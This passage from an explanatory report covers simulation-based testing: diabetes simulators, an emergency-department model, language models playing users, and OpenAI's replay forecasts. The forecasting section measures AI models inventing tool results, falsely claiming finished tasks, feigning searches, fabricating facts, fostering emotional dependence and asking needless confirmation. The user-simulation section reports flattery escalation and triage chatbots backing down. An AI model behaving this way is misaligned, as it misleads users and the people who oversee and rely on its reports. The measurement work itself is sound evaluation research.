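1. The virtual patient eats breakfast, and glucose passes from the stomach through the gut into the blood.
2. A simulated sensor reports the glucose level under the skin, which lags behind the blood, and adds a realistic error.
3. The controller receives this reading and chooses a dose. It has no access to the patient's parameters.
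4. A simulated pump delivers the dose, which takes time to reach the blood.
5. The equations calculate the new glucose level, and the cycle starts again.

The two delays make the task hard. In the 2013 version of the simulator, the average virtual adult needs one unit of insulin for about 16 grams of carbohydrate, so a 50-gram breakfast calls for about 3 units. By a common clinical rule, each extra unit lowers this adult's glucose by about 40 mg/dL. An hour after breakfast, glucose may still be rising because the insulin already delivered has yet to act. If the controller responds by giving 2 units too many, the patient's glucose will head towards 40 mg/dL before lunch instead of returning to 120.

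Kovatchev and colleagues saw this pattern when they simulated days with three meals. A controller that reacted only to glucose readings tended to give too much insulin and cause low glucose a few hours after meals, as a similar one had done in people. A controller that knew about meals in advance mostly avoided this. They add that different settings might have improved the first controller. Simulating three meals a day was also outside the range that the FDA had accepted.

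Simulating a full day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, and allows tests that would be unethical in people. In one test, a simulated insulin pump jammed at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, while the same drop took more than two hours in one with low sensitivity. An engineer could use these times to decide how quickly an alarm must sound.

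### How the simulator compared with human trials

Later trials of controllers found low glucose far more often in real patients than in virtual ones, as *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports. The developers traced the problem partly to the equation for glucose use (U). In real patients, insulin acts more strongly once glucose drops below a certain level, so glucose can then fall faster. The 2013 version of the simulator added this effect, along with glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release more glucose.

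*In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) compared both versions with 96 post-meal glucose curves from 24 patients. For each curve, 100 virtual adults received the same meal and insulin as the real patient, and Visentin kept the virtual adult whose glucose matched best.

| Measure | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
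| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Share of time with high glucose | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |

This test was generous because it used the best of 100 virtual patients, selected after the real result was known. The 2008 version still missed about half of the low-glucose episodes, which is strong evidence against it. The test is weaker evidence for the 2013 version. It shows that this version contains patients who resemble the real ones after a meal, but not that the version could have predicted the trial beforehand. The 2013 version also overstated the time with low glucose by half.

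In the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator, the same meal gives a virtual patient the same glucose curve at any hour. Real people's response to insulin changes during the day, so no single virtual patient could match one person's glucose after both breakfast and dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, added these changes and the overnight rise in glucose that many patients have, which extended the simulator's range from one meal to one day. The evidence for the daily changes came from 20 patients, whom Visentin's earlier work had sorted into seven patterns, so some patterns must rest on only two or three people.

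### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Most insulin controllers that use reinforcement learning are still developed and tested in this simulator, according to *GUIDE* (2026). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used Simglucose, a free program based on the 2008 version, because the official 2013 and 2017 programs have no academic licence. In January 2026, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used the same program to test a learned controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. The 2008 version is known to produce too few dangerous episodes, so a low rate of them in such a test is weak evidence of safety.

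Training and testing on the same equations can also hide failures. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained its controller on doses that a conventional controller had given to virtual patients, then tested it in the same simulator. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulator from the same family of equations and kept some virtual patients out of training. They tested eight learning methods designed to keep harm below a set limit. Controllers that had stayed below the limit on their training patients often exceeded it on the new ones.

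The researchers then added a shield, a second model that predicts the patient's glucose after each possible dose and steers the controller away from dangerous doses. This raised the time in the target range by 13–14% for the stronger methods. But the new patients were still simulated with the same kind of equations as the old ones, so the drop in safety could be larger in real people.

A simulator can also check another test method, because the tester can see what a controller does to the virtual patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) used 30 virtual patients to examine how researchers score controllers on old hospital records. Researchers usually first average these records over fixed blocks of time. If a nurse measures high glucose at 1:00 and raises the insulin at 1:20, a four-hour block can make the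 high reading look like a result of the extra insulin. This reversal affected over 70% of the pairs that Frost and colleagues examined in real intensive-care records.

They generated records from the virtual patients, trained three kinds of controller on them, and ran the controllers back in the simulator. Every controller trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the one that had produced the records. The usual score, calculated from the blocked records, had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the controllers achieved. With the original timings, the score was fairly accurate. The intervals between decisions were random, while real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the error may differ in practice. The warning still applies widely, since 45 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had tested their models only on past records, and three had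 run a human trial.

Researchers have tested some neural-network insulin controllers in patients. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, describes a pilot trial of one controller that kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established controller. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes another that six adults used at home for a week. That network closely imitated the doses of an existing algorithm, so its results provide little evidence about controllers that learn their own dosing strategy.

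### A simulated emergency department

In a hospital, patients wait because other patients are using the beds, doctors and scanners. An agent-based model simulates this by representing each person as an agent, letting the agents follow rules and compete for resources, and recording what happens. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard, May 2026) used one to test prediction models under mass-casualty conditions, for which hospitals have few or no records.

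The researchers tested a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a small neural network. Each predicts at arrival whether a patient will spend more than four hours in the emergency department. The researchers trained the models on MIMIC-IV, a public database that includes 425,087 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019, and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

At each step of the simulation, new patients arrive at random around a set hourly rate. The most urgent patients get free beds first, and patients in beds receive treatment as staff and equipment become available. Almost every detail of a simulated patient comes from a real patient in the test set: age, vital signs, symptoms, other illnesses, past admissions, urgency, and the order and length of the steps of care. The simulation calculates only the waiting time and the resulting total stay.

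To do this, the researchers had to remove the waiting that was already in the records. MIMIC-IV gives the time at which staff recorded each step, so the gap between two steps can include both waiting and care. The researchers treated unusually long gaps as partly waiting and cut them to a limit:

limit = median gap + 3 × 1.4826 × typical deviation from the median.

If a blood test usually follows triage by 30 minutes, with a typical deviation of 10 minutes, the limit is about 74 minutes. A recorded gap of two hours is then shortened to 74 minutes of care, and the simulation adds any wait caused by crowding.

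With arrivals, staff and equipment calibrated to the Boston hospital, the median simulated stay was 5.81 hours, compared with 5.85 in the real data. The range of simulated stays included the real stay for 79% of patients, but for only 63% of those in the second most urgent category. This check is easier to pass than it looks, because the simulation copied the steps of care from the same visits it was compared with.

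### How the prediction models fared

The researchers simulated four-day emergencies with more arrivals, fewer clinicians or slower laboratory tests, changing one condition at a time and running each scenario 1,000 times. The last two columns are for the gradient-boosting model, which missed the fewest long stays. Sensitivity is the share of long stays it predicted.

| Scenario | Median stay | Stays over 4 hours | Sensitivity | Long stays missed per 100 patients |
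|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 5.8 hours | 75% | 95% | 4.1 |
| 10% more arrivals | 6.7 hours | 81% | 92% | 6.2 |
| 20% more arrivals | 9.1 hours | 87% | 91% | 8.0 |
| 20% fewer clinicians | 8.7 hours | 88% | 92% | 7.2 |
| 20 minutes more per laboratory test | 8.4 hours | 89% | 92% | 7.2 |

With 20% more arrivals, the model's sensitivity falls only from 95% to 91%, but its predictions of short stays become much less reliable. Whatever the conditions, it predicts that about 90 in every 100 patients will stay more than four hours. On a normal day, about four of the other ten also stay that long. With the extra arrivals, eight of the ten do, which is hardly better than the 87% for all patients under those conditions, and a manager who counted on those ten beds becoming free would be wrong about most of them.

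Some decline in accuracy was inevitable because the models use only facts about the patient. The simulation copied those facts unchanged, so the predictions stayed the same while the stays got longer. The simulation is useful for estimating how fast the errors grow. Delos Reyes and colleagues suggest also giving such models information about the state of the hospital.

The term "mass casualty" overstates these scenarios. The extra patients were copies of ordinary ones, spread over four days, so the study tested crowding but not a change in the kind of patient. After an earthquake, dozens of people with crush injuries might arrive within an hour. The researchers acknowledge that only records from real emergencies could validate the results.

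### Why a good match to the past may not be enough

When researchers calibrate a simulator to past data, several settings of its unknown parameters can fit the data equally well but produce different predictions for a condition that has never occurred. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

Suppose every patient passes through a triage desk that can handle c people an hour, and then spends f minutes in the rest of the department. If a people arrive per hour at random and the time each one needs at the desk also varies randomly, a standard queueing formula gives

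average stay = f + 60/(c − a) minutes.

The hospital's records show ten arrivals an hour and an average stay of 240 minutes. Both of the settings below reproduce that exactly.

| Arrivals per hour | Fast desk: c = 15, f = 228 | Slow desk: c = 12.5, f = 216 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the past) | 228 + 12 = 240 minutes | 216 + 24 = 240 minutes |
| 11 | 228 + 15 = 243 minutes | 216 + 40 = 256 minutes |
| 12 | 228 + 20 = 248 minutes | 216 + 120 = 336 minutes |
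| 13 | 228 + 30 = 258 minutes | The queue keeps growing |

If arrivals rise by 20% and stay there, the average stay increases by 8 minutes with the fast desk and 96 with the slow one. Timing patients at the desk would show which setting is right, because they would spend 12 minutes there if the desk is fast and 24 if it is slow. Records from unusually busy days would also help, but more data on the average stay at ten arrivals an hour would not.

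The emergency-department model has the same weakness, because its builders had to guess how much of each recorded gap was waiting, using a cutoff they chose by calibration. A lower cutoff, combined with fewer staff, might reproduce the past about as well but predict much longer stays in an emergency. The 1,000 runs of each scenario don't cover this uncertainty, because they vary chance events but keep the calibrated settings fixed. A safer method is to run every setting that fits the past and report the full range of results, which a credibility assessment could then examine.

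The diabetes model has many more parameters than the queue. Visentin explains that when researchers have measured only glucose and insulin in the blood, many combinations of absorption, production and use fit the same readings. To choose among them, Visentin looked for the parameters that minimise

misfit to the readings + distance from the values expected beforehand.

When the readings don't determine a patient's parameters, the estimates depend on the expected values. Visentin took these values from the simulator's own virtual adults, and the estimates for 47 real patients had a similar distribution to those adults' parameters. This agreement is weak evidence that the virtual adults have the right parameters, because the choice of expected values partly produced it.

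### Mechanisms compared with fitted generators

A generator trained on the Boston records could produce more elderly patients, or more with chest pain. If used to generate records for a surge in arrivals, it would probably keep the old relation between a patient's condition and length of stay, because a patient's record doesn't describe the queue. The agent-based model can produce the longer stays because it simulates the competition for beds and staff. But a fitted generator can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down as a rule, such as doctors ordering fewer tests when the waiting room is full. Delos Reyes and colleagues combined the two approaches sensibly by copying the patients, whom the records describe well, and simulating the waiting.

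A mechanistic simulator can predict the effects of new conditions only if its equations include variables for them. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the UVA/Padova simulator has no variable for physical activity. Exercise can lower glucose sharply, but a controller that gives a full insulin dose just before a run could still pass on all 300 virtual patients. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes a simulator that includes exercise. Its results did not differ significantly from those of real patients who had the same meals, exercise and controller, but the comparison involved only about 20 people, too few to rule out a difference in uncommon events such as severely low glucose.

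## Can language models play the users?

The virtual diabetes patients are sets of equations. They can produce a glucose reading, but they can't describe a symptom badly or misunderstand an answer. To test how a chatbot handles people who do, testers often have a second language model play the user. Unlike a replayed conversation, this simulated user can respond to whatever the chatbot says. It is also cheap. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report that an average maths-tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a paid person and 9 cents with one of their simulators.

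### The parts of a simulated user

A common design comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built for agents. An agent here is a language model that can operate software, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. In one task, the simulated user is a shopper called Mei Davis.

| Part | In the Mei Davis task |
|---|---|
| Persona | Mei Davis, postcode 80217, who is in debt, sad and very brief |
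| Goal | Return a water bottle, and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions |
| Private facts | If she can do only one of these, she prefers the one that saves more, but she wants to know both amounts |
| Rule for revealing them | Mention both requests together |
| Stopping rule | The simulator sends a fixed stop signal |
| Grader | A program checks the shop's database and looks for two amounts in the agent's messages |

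A successful run might go as follows. Mei asks to return the bottle and exchange the other two items. The agent asks who she is, finds her order and checks the shop's policy, which allows only one return or exchange per order. It tells her she has to choose, and she asks what each option would save. The agent looks up the prices and tells her the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She picks the return and confirms it, the agent submits it, and she ends the conversation.

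To pass, the agent must record the return, change nothing else in the database, and include both amounts in its messages. The wording of the conversation can vary, which makes grading quick and consistent. But an agent that submitted the return without asking Mei to confirm would also pass, even though that breaks the shop's policy.

Medical simulators often vary the persona more. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, sets each virtual patient's personality, education, health literacy and recall. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of these patients to check their behavior, such as whether a patient with poor recall could recite drug doses when they shouldn't be able to. Automatic checks are harder to trust. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a language model judged that 96.6%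 of 8,210 medical details matched the patient's profile. But on a subset of deliberately altered details, its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### τ-bench since 2024

Both models generate text partly at random, so the same task can go differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has an estimated 15/28, or 54%, chance of succeeding in both of two attempts.

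In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its estimated chance of completing a retail task eight times in a row was about 25%. If all the retail tasks had been equally hard, that chance would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Agents have since improved, and auditors have found faults in the tests. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company where the benchmark originated, corrects many of these problems and reports scores of about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. It also adds harder tests. In one, agents must search 698 bank documents, and the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. In another, simulated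 callers interrupt and speak over background noise, and voice agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks.

In September 2026, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues asked AI systems to build the customer-service agent in *τ^τ-Bench*. Agents built by the best system, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, while agents built by experts passed 82.2%. The successor benchmarks are therefore far from solved, but all these scores depend on simulated customers behaving enough like real ones.

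### Medical chatbots and 1,298 people

Bean and colleagues (2025) tested this for medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

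When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Communication failed in both directions. People often left out details that the chatbot needed, and small differences in wording could change its advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but many participants failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. So about half of the loss happened before the chatbot named a condition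 and about half afterwards.

The researchers then had a language model play the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the people did. The simulator had the same scenario as the participants, but it probably described the symptoms more completely, and its medical knowledge would have helped it recognise the right suggestion. A hospital that relied on the simulated result would have overestimated how many people the chatbot would help.

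The participants were acting too. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study of similar conversations, points out that people who act out a scenario online have less at stake than real patients and may react less emotionally. Real consultations would be a better comparison, but privacy makes them hard to get, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares virtual patients with the human actors who help train doctors.

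### The same customer-service tasks with real people

In τ-bench, researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and leave the agent, task and grader unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* and compared them with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%. A company relying on that highest figure would have expected 22.2% of conversations to fail instead of 36.4%, or about two-fifths fewer failures than with people.

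The simulators made the agent's work easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and they complained less when something went wrong. *PSI-Bench* (2026) describes a similar problem in counselling, where simulated patients can be so cooperative and improve so quickly that they raise the counsellor's score.

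A simulator can lower an agent's score without being realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues in which simulators trained on real users' messages made assistants appear to perform substantially worse. Zhou and colleagues tested a simulator of this kind, UserLM-8B, and the agent succeeded less often with it than with human users. But UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and the researchers attribute the low success rate to its trouble following instructions.

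*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-4o agent's success with simulated users and with American participants on 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty. The study chose three tasks at each of six simulated success rates, measured over five runs: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, and the average with people was 45.2%. These averages were close because large errors partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks that always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on those with a simulated rate of 60%. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 points.

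Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group would have had higher success rates in a second round of simulation too. The choice of tasks can't explain the differences in the kinds of failure.

| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the agent caused | 48.9% | 24.5% |
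| Failures that the user caused | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Conversations with missing or wrong information in the agent's answers | 31.4% | 12.2–23.6% |
| Conversations with an unnecessary action by the agent | 5.6% | 7.6–13.3% |

For the first two rows, the researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The ranges cover the different groups of participants. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would probably work on the agent's accuracy, when the larger problem was that people misunderstood the agent or did only part of the task. Some of those human errors may be artefacts of the study, because participants had to remember instructions about Mei Davis, and someone returning a real water bottle wouldn't.

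### Dialect and age

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent served some people much worse than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the US were smaller and not statistically significant.

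The simulated user could not show this, because it produced a single success rate for everyone. Its average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the two groups, but whatever the cause, the simulated user was less accurate for the people whom the agent served worst.

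### Stereotyped personas

Telling the model to play an older Black woman or a young man in Lagos may not fix this, because the evidence suggests that such personas are often too uniform and too stereotypical.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using that person's demographic details and their descriptions of their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. The simulated people resembled one another much more than the real ones did, most of all in conversations about emotional wellbeing. When asked to discuss a topic, they favoured subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while only the real people brought up abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The simulated people also recited their demographic details and stated preferences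 more, scoring 3.62 on a 10-point scale for this, compared with 1.36 for the real people.

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones have the same problem to some degree. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,052 American adults, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. With only a demographic profile, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3%, so the profile revealed almost nothing about the individual.

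The simulated sample's answers also varied too little, and its opinions followed political ideology too closely. A simulated conservative, for example, would be more consistently conservative than most real conservatives. A test with such users could miss most of the variety within each demographic group, even if it included every group.

### Simulated people based on interviews

Park and colleagues tested whether richer information would help. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions, and the participants also filled in surveys. The researchers put this material in the model's prompt, leaving out the questions they planned to test. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

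| Information given to the model | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

This is strong evidence that people's own accounts make simulations of them more accurate. Combining interviews and surveys also reduced the distortions, closing about half the typical gap between the demographic simulations and the real sample. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers closed about 69% of it.

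The richer information did not help in economic games, where participants decided how to share or risk real money. The error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 when participants' own repeated choices were used as the prediction. This matters for testing chatbots, because a conversation is also a series of actions. Someone's opinions on religion may be a poor guide to whether they will mention a headache or ignore advice to go to hospital. Two-hour interviews are also expensive to collect. *InterviewSim* (2026) instead builds its simulated people from published interviews, but the people who give them are an unusual sample.

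### Using simulated users to find faults

A simulated user can expose a fault without being typical. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test chatbots that decide how urgently someone needs care. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but they tended to back down when the patient minimised the symptom, for example by writing that the bleeding had basically stopped. In tests for a service in Kenya, the chatbot at first stuck to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers changed the prompt and the software around the model, it stuck to its advice every time.

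Real patients do play down symptoms, so the fault was worth fixing however often it occurs. The final result is weaker evidence that the fault is gone, because the developers had worked on these scenarios. Testing on new scenarios would give better evidence.

Testers can also make a simulated patient communicate less clearly and measure how much a medical model's diagnostic accuracy falls. In *VeriSim* (2026), it fell from 79.2% to 63.1% for one model and from 64.2% to 41.8% for another. As with the altered patient stories described earlier, these figures don't predict accuracy in a clinic.

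Some faults can be found only with realistic users. Kirk and colleagues found that flattery built up in real conversations because when a person became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply. When simulated users became more flattering, the model flattered less. A developer could therefore run thousands of simulated conversations and miss this kind of escalation.

### Using them to rank systems

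Simulated users can rank systems correctly even when the scores are too high. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same overall order as real people did. They predicted individual preferences poorly, identifying a person's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They also strongly favoured whichever model came first in their prompt, choosing it 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, so the overall order was correct only because the researchers had randomised the positions.

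Larger comparisons are also encouraging. In *GAUGE* (2026), simulated users and an AI judge ranked 25 agents in almost the same order as an objective measure of task success, with a correlation of 0.94. *AutoSim* (2026) had simulated users rank 12 search systems and got a rank correlation of 0.66 with the official order, so about 55 of the 66 pairs were in the right order. Among the six systems closest in quality, the correlation fell to 0.33 on one year's data, or about 10 of 15 pairs, but was 0.87 on the next year's. A language model that judged the relevance of the search results without a persona ranked the systems about as well, so imitating a user added little to the ranking.

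The persona seems to matter more in longer conversations. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people used nine models for maths tutoring or writing. Giving simulators a detailed profile of the user instead of basic instructions raised their correlation with people's ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The higher figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation they then tried to match. If a bad tutor confused a student, for example, the profile might describe frequent requests for clarification, which would help the simulator give that tutor a low rating. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that, on the same conversations, specially trained simulators agreed with people's ratings better than prompted ones did.

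Simulated users are therefore a reasonable way to reduce 20 candidate systems to three or four. They are much less reliable for choosing between the last two, especially if one works better for people the simulator imitates badly.

### Using them to predict rates

The evidence that language models can stand in for users is weakest for predicting how often a system will fail. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulated results alone do not show which figure is closer to the agent's success rate with real customers.

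A simulator can still produce success rates close to those seen with real users. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap in success rates at each level. GPT-4o had the smallest gap of the simulators in their main results, at 9.6 points, while separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. But GPT-4o was also among the worst at imitating how people write, so a tester who picked the most natural-sounding simulator would not have chosen it. When the researchers rewrote another simulator's instructions to make it behave more like a person, some of its habits became more realistic, but its gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

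The benchmark's grader can also get the success rate wrong. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partly successful. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer can't inspect the shop's database, but the two measures aren't interchangeable.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulators and a smaller, varied set with people. A tester could then apply the *Sim2Val* correction to the simulated success rate. For example, an agent might succeed on 78% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. If 100 of those tasks are also run with people, and the agent succeeds on 76% of them with simulated users but 62% with people, the correction subtracts the 14-point difference from 78% to give 64%. As with serious crashes, the correction is little help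 for very rare failures, because the conversations with people would probably contain none.

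## Does replaying conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

A company whose chatbot is already in use can test the next version on records of real conversations instead of inventing users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays these conversations with an unreleased model, a method they call deployment simulation. As with log replay in driving, the recorded people can't react to the new system. Deployment simulation limits this problem by stopping after the new model gives a single answer.

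### From old conversations to a forecast

1. The testers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
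4. The testers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the graders, which are written instructions that a language model follows to flag each behaviour. The share of answers flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders go through the new model's real conversations, and the testers compare the two rates.

Freezing the graders stops the team from adjusting them later until the forecast looks right. Suppose the graders flag 40 of 200,000 replayed answers for inventing a tool's output, and later flag 60 of 200,000 real ones. The real rate is then 30 per 100,000, which is 1.5 times the forecast of 20.

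Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task, in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for the first two models were retrospective, but the researchers registered those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

### Which behaviours became more common?

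OpenAI's usual safety tests include hard prompts, real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. These cover nine of the 20 behaviours, all of them kinds of disallowed content, so the three releases give 27 comparisons between hard prompts and replay. In 13 of the 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these 13, and the hard prompts in 7.

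Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model answered those prompts unsafely, so the measured rate stayed at zero while the real rate changed by a factor of up to 18. This is a serious weakness in the hard prompts, but it also means that much of replay's lead comes from one uninformative set of prompts. Without extremism, replay scores 9 of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 of 10.

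Testers also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. Among the large changes, replay was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2. The replayed rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 answers, while the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

### How close were the forecast rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts for all three models were off by a median factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

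| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
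| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, replay predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. In the last row, it predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

A forecast is worth the effort only if it beats the free alternative of assuming that nothing will change. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast rate p against the k flagged answers among n real ones:

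score = −(k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)) / n.

A lower score is better because it means the forecast gave the real count a higher probability. Replay scored better than "no change" on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. If chance alone decided which method did better on each behaviour, replay would do at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test provides no evidence that replay is better overall.

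Common behaviours have the most influence on this average. Replay's loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled its gain on tool results. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, without which the two methods would have performed almost equally well.

Replay predicted the new model's rate more accurately than assuming no change did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference is inevitable, because assuming no change is bound to work well where rates changed little. But large changes are the ones a company most needs to know about before release.

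Across all three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less informative than it sounds because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude guess will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for "no change".

### What the team knew when it made the forecasts

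The researchers first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors in the baselines, one in the hard-prompt estimates and the other a miscopied GPT-5.2 rate. The table gives the p-values for replay's advantage at each stage.

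| Version | Against "no change" | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, real rates still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made replay look worse, so the team doesn't seem to have chosen them to favour its method. But the only forecasts completed before release did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final result against hard prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

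### Separating two sources of error

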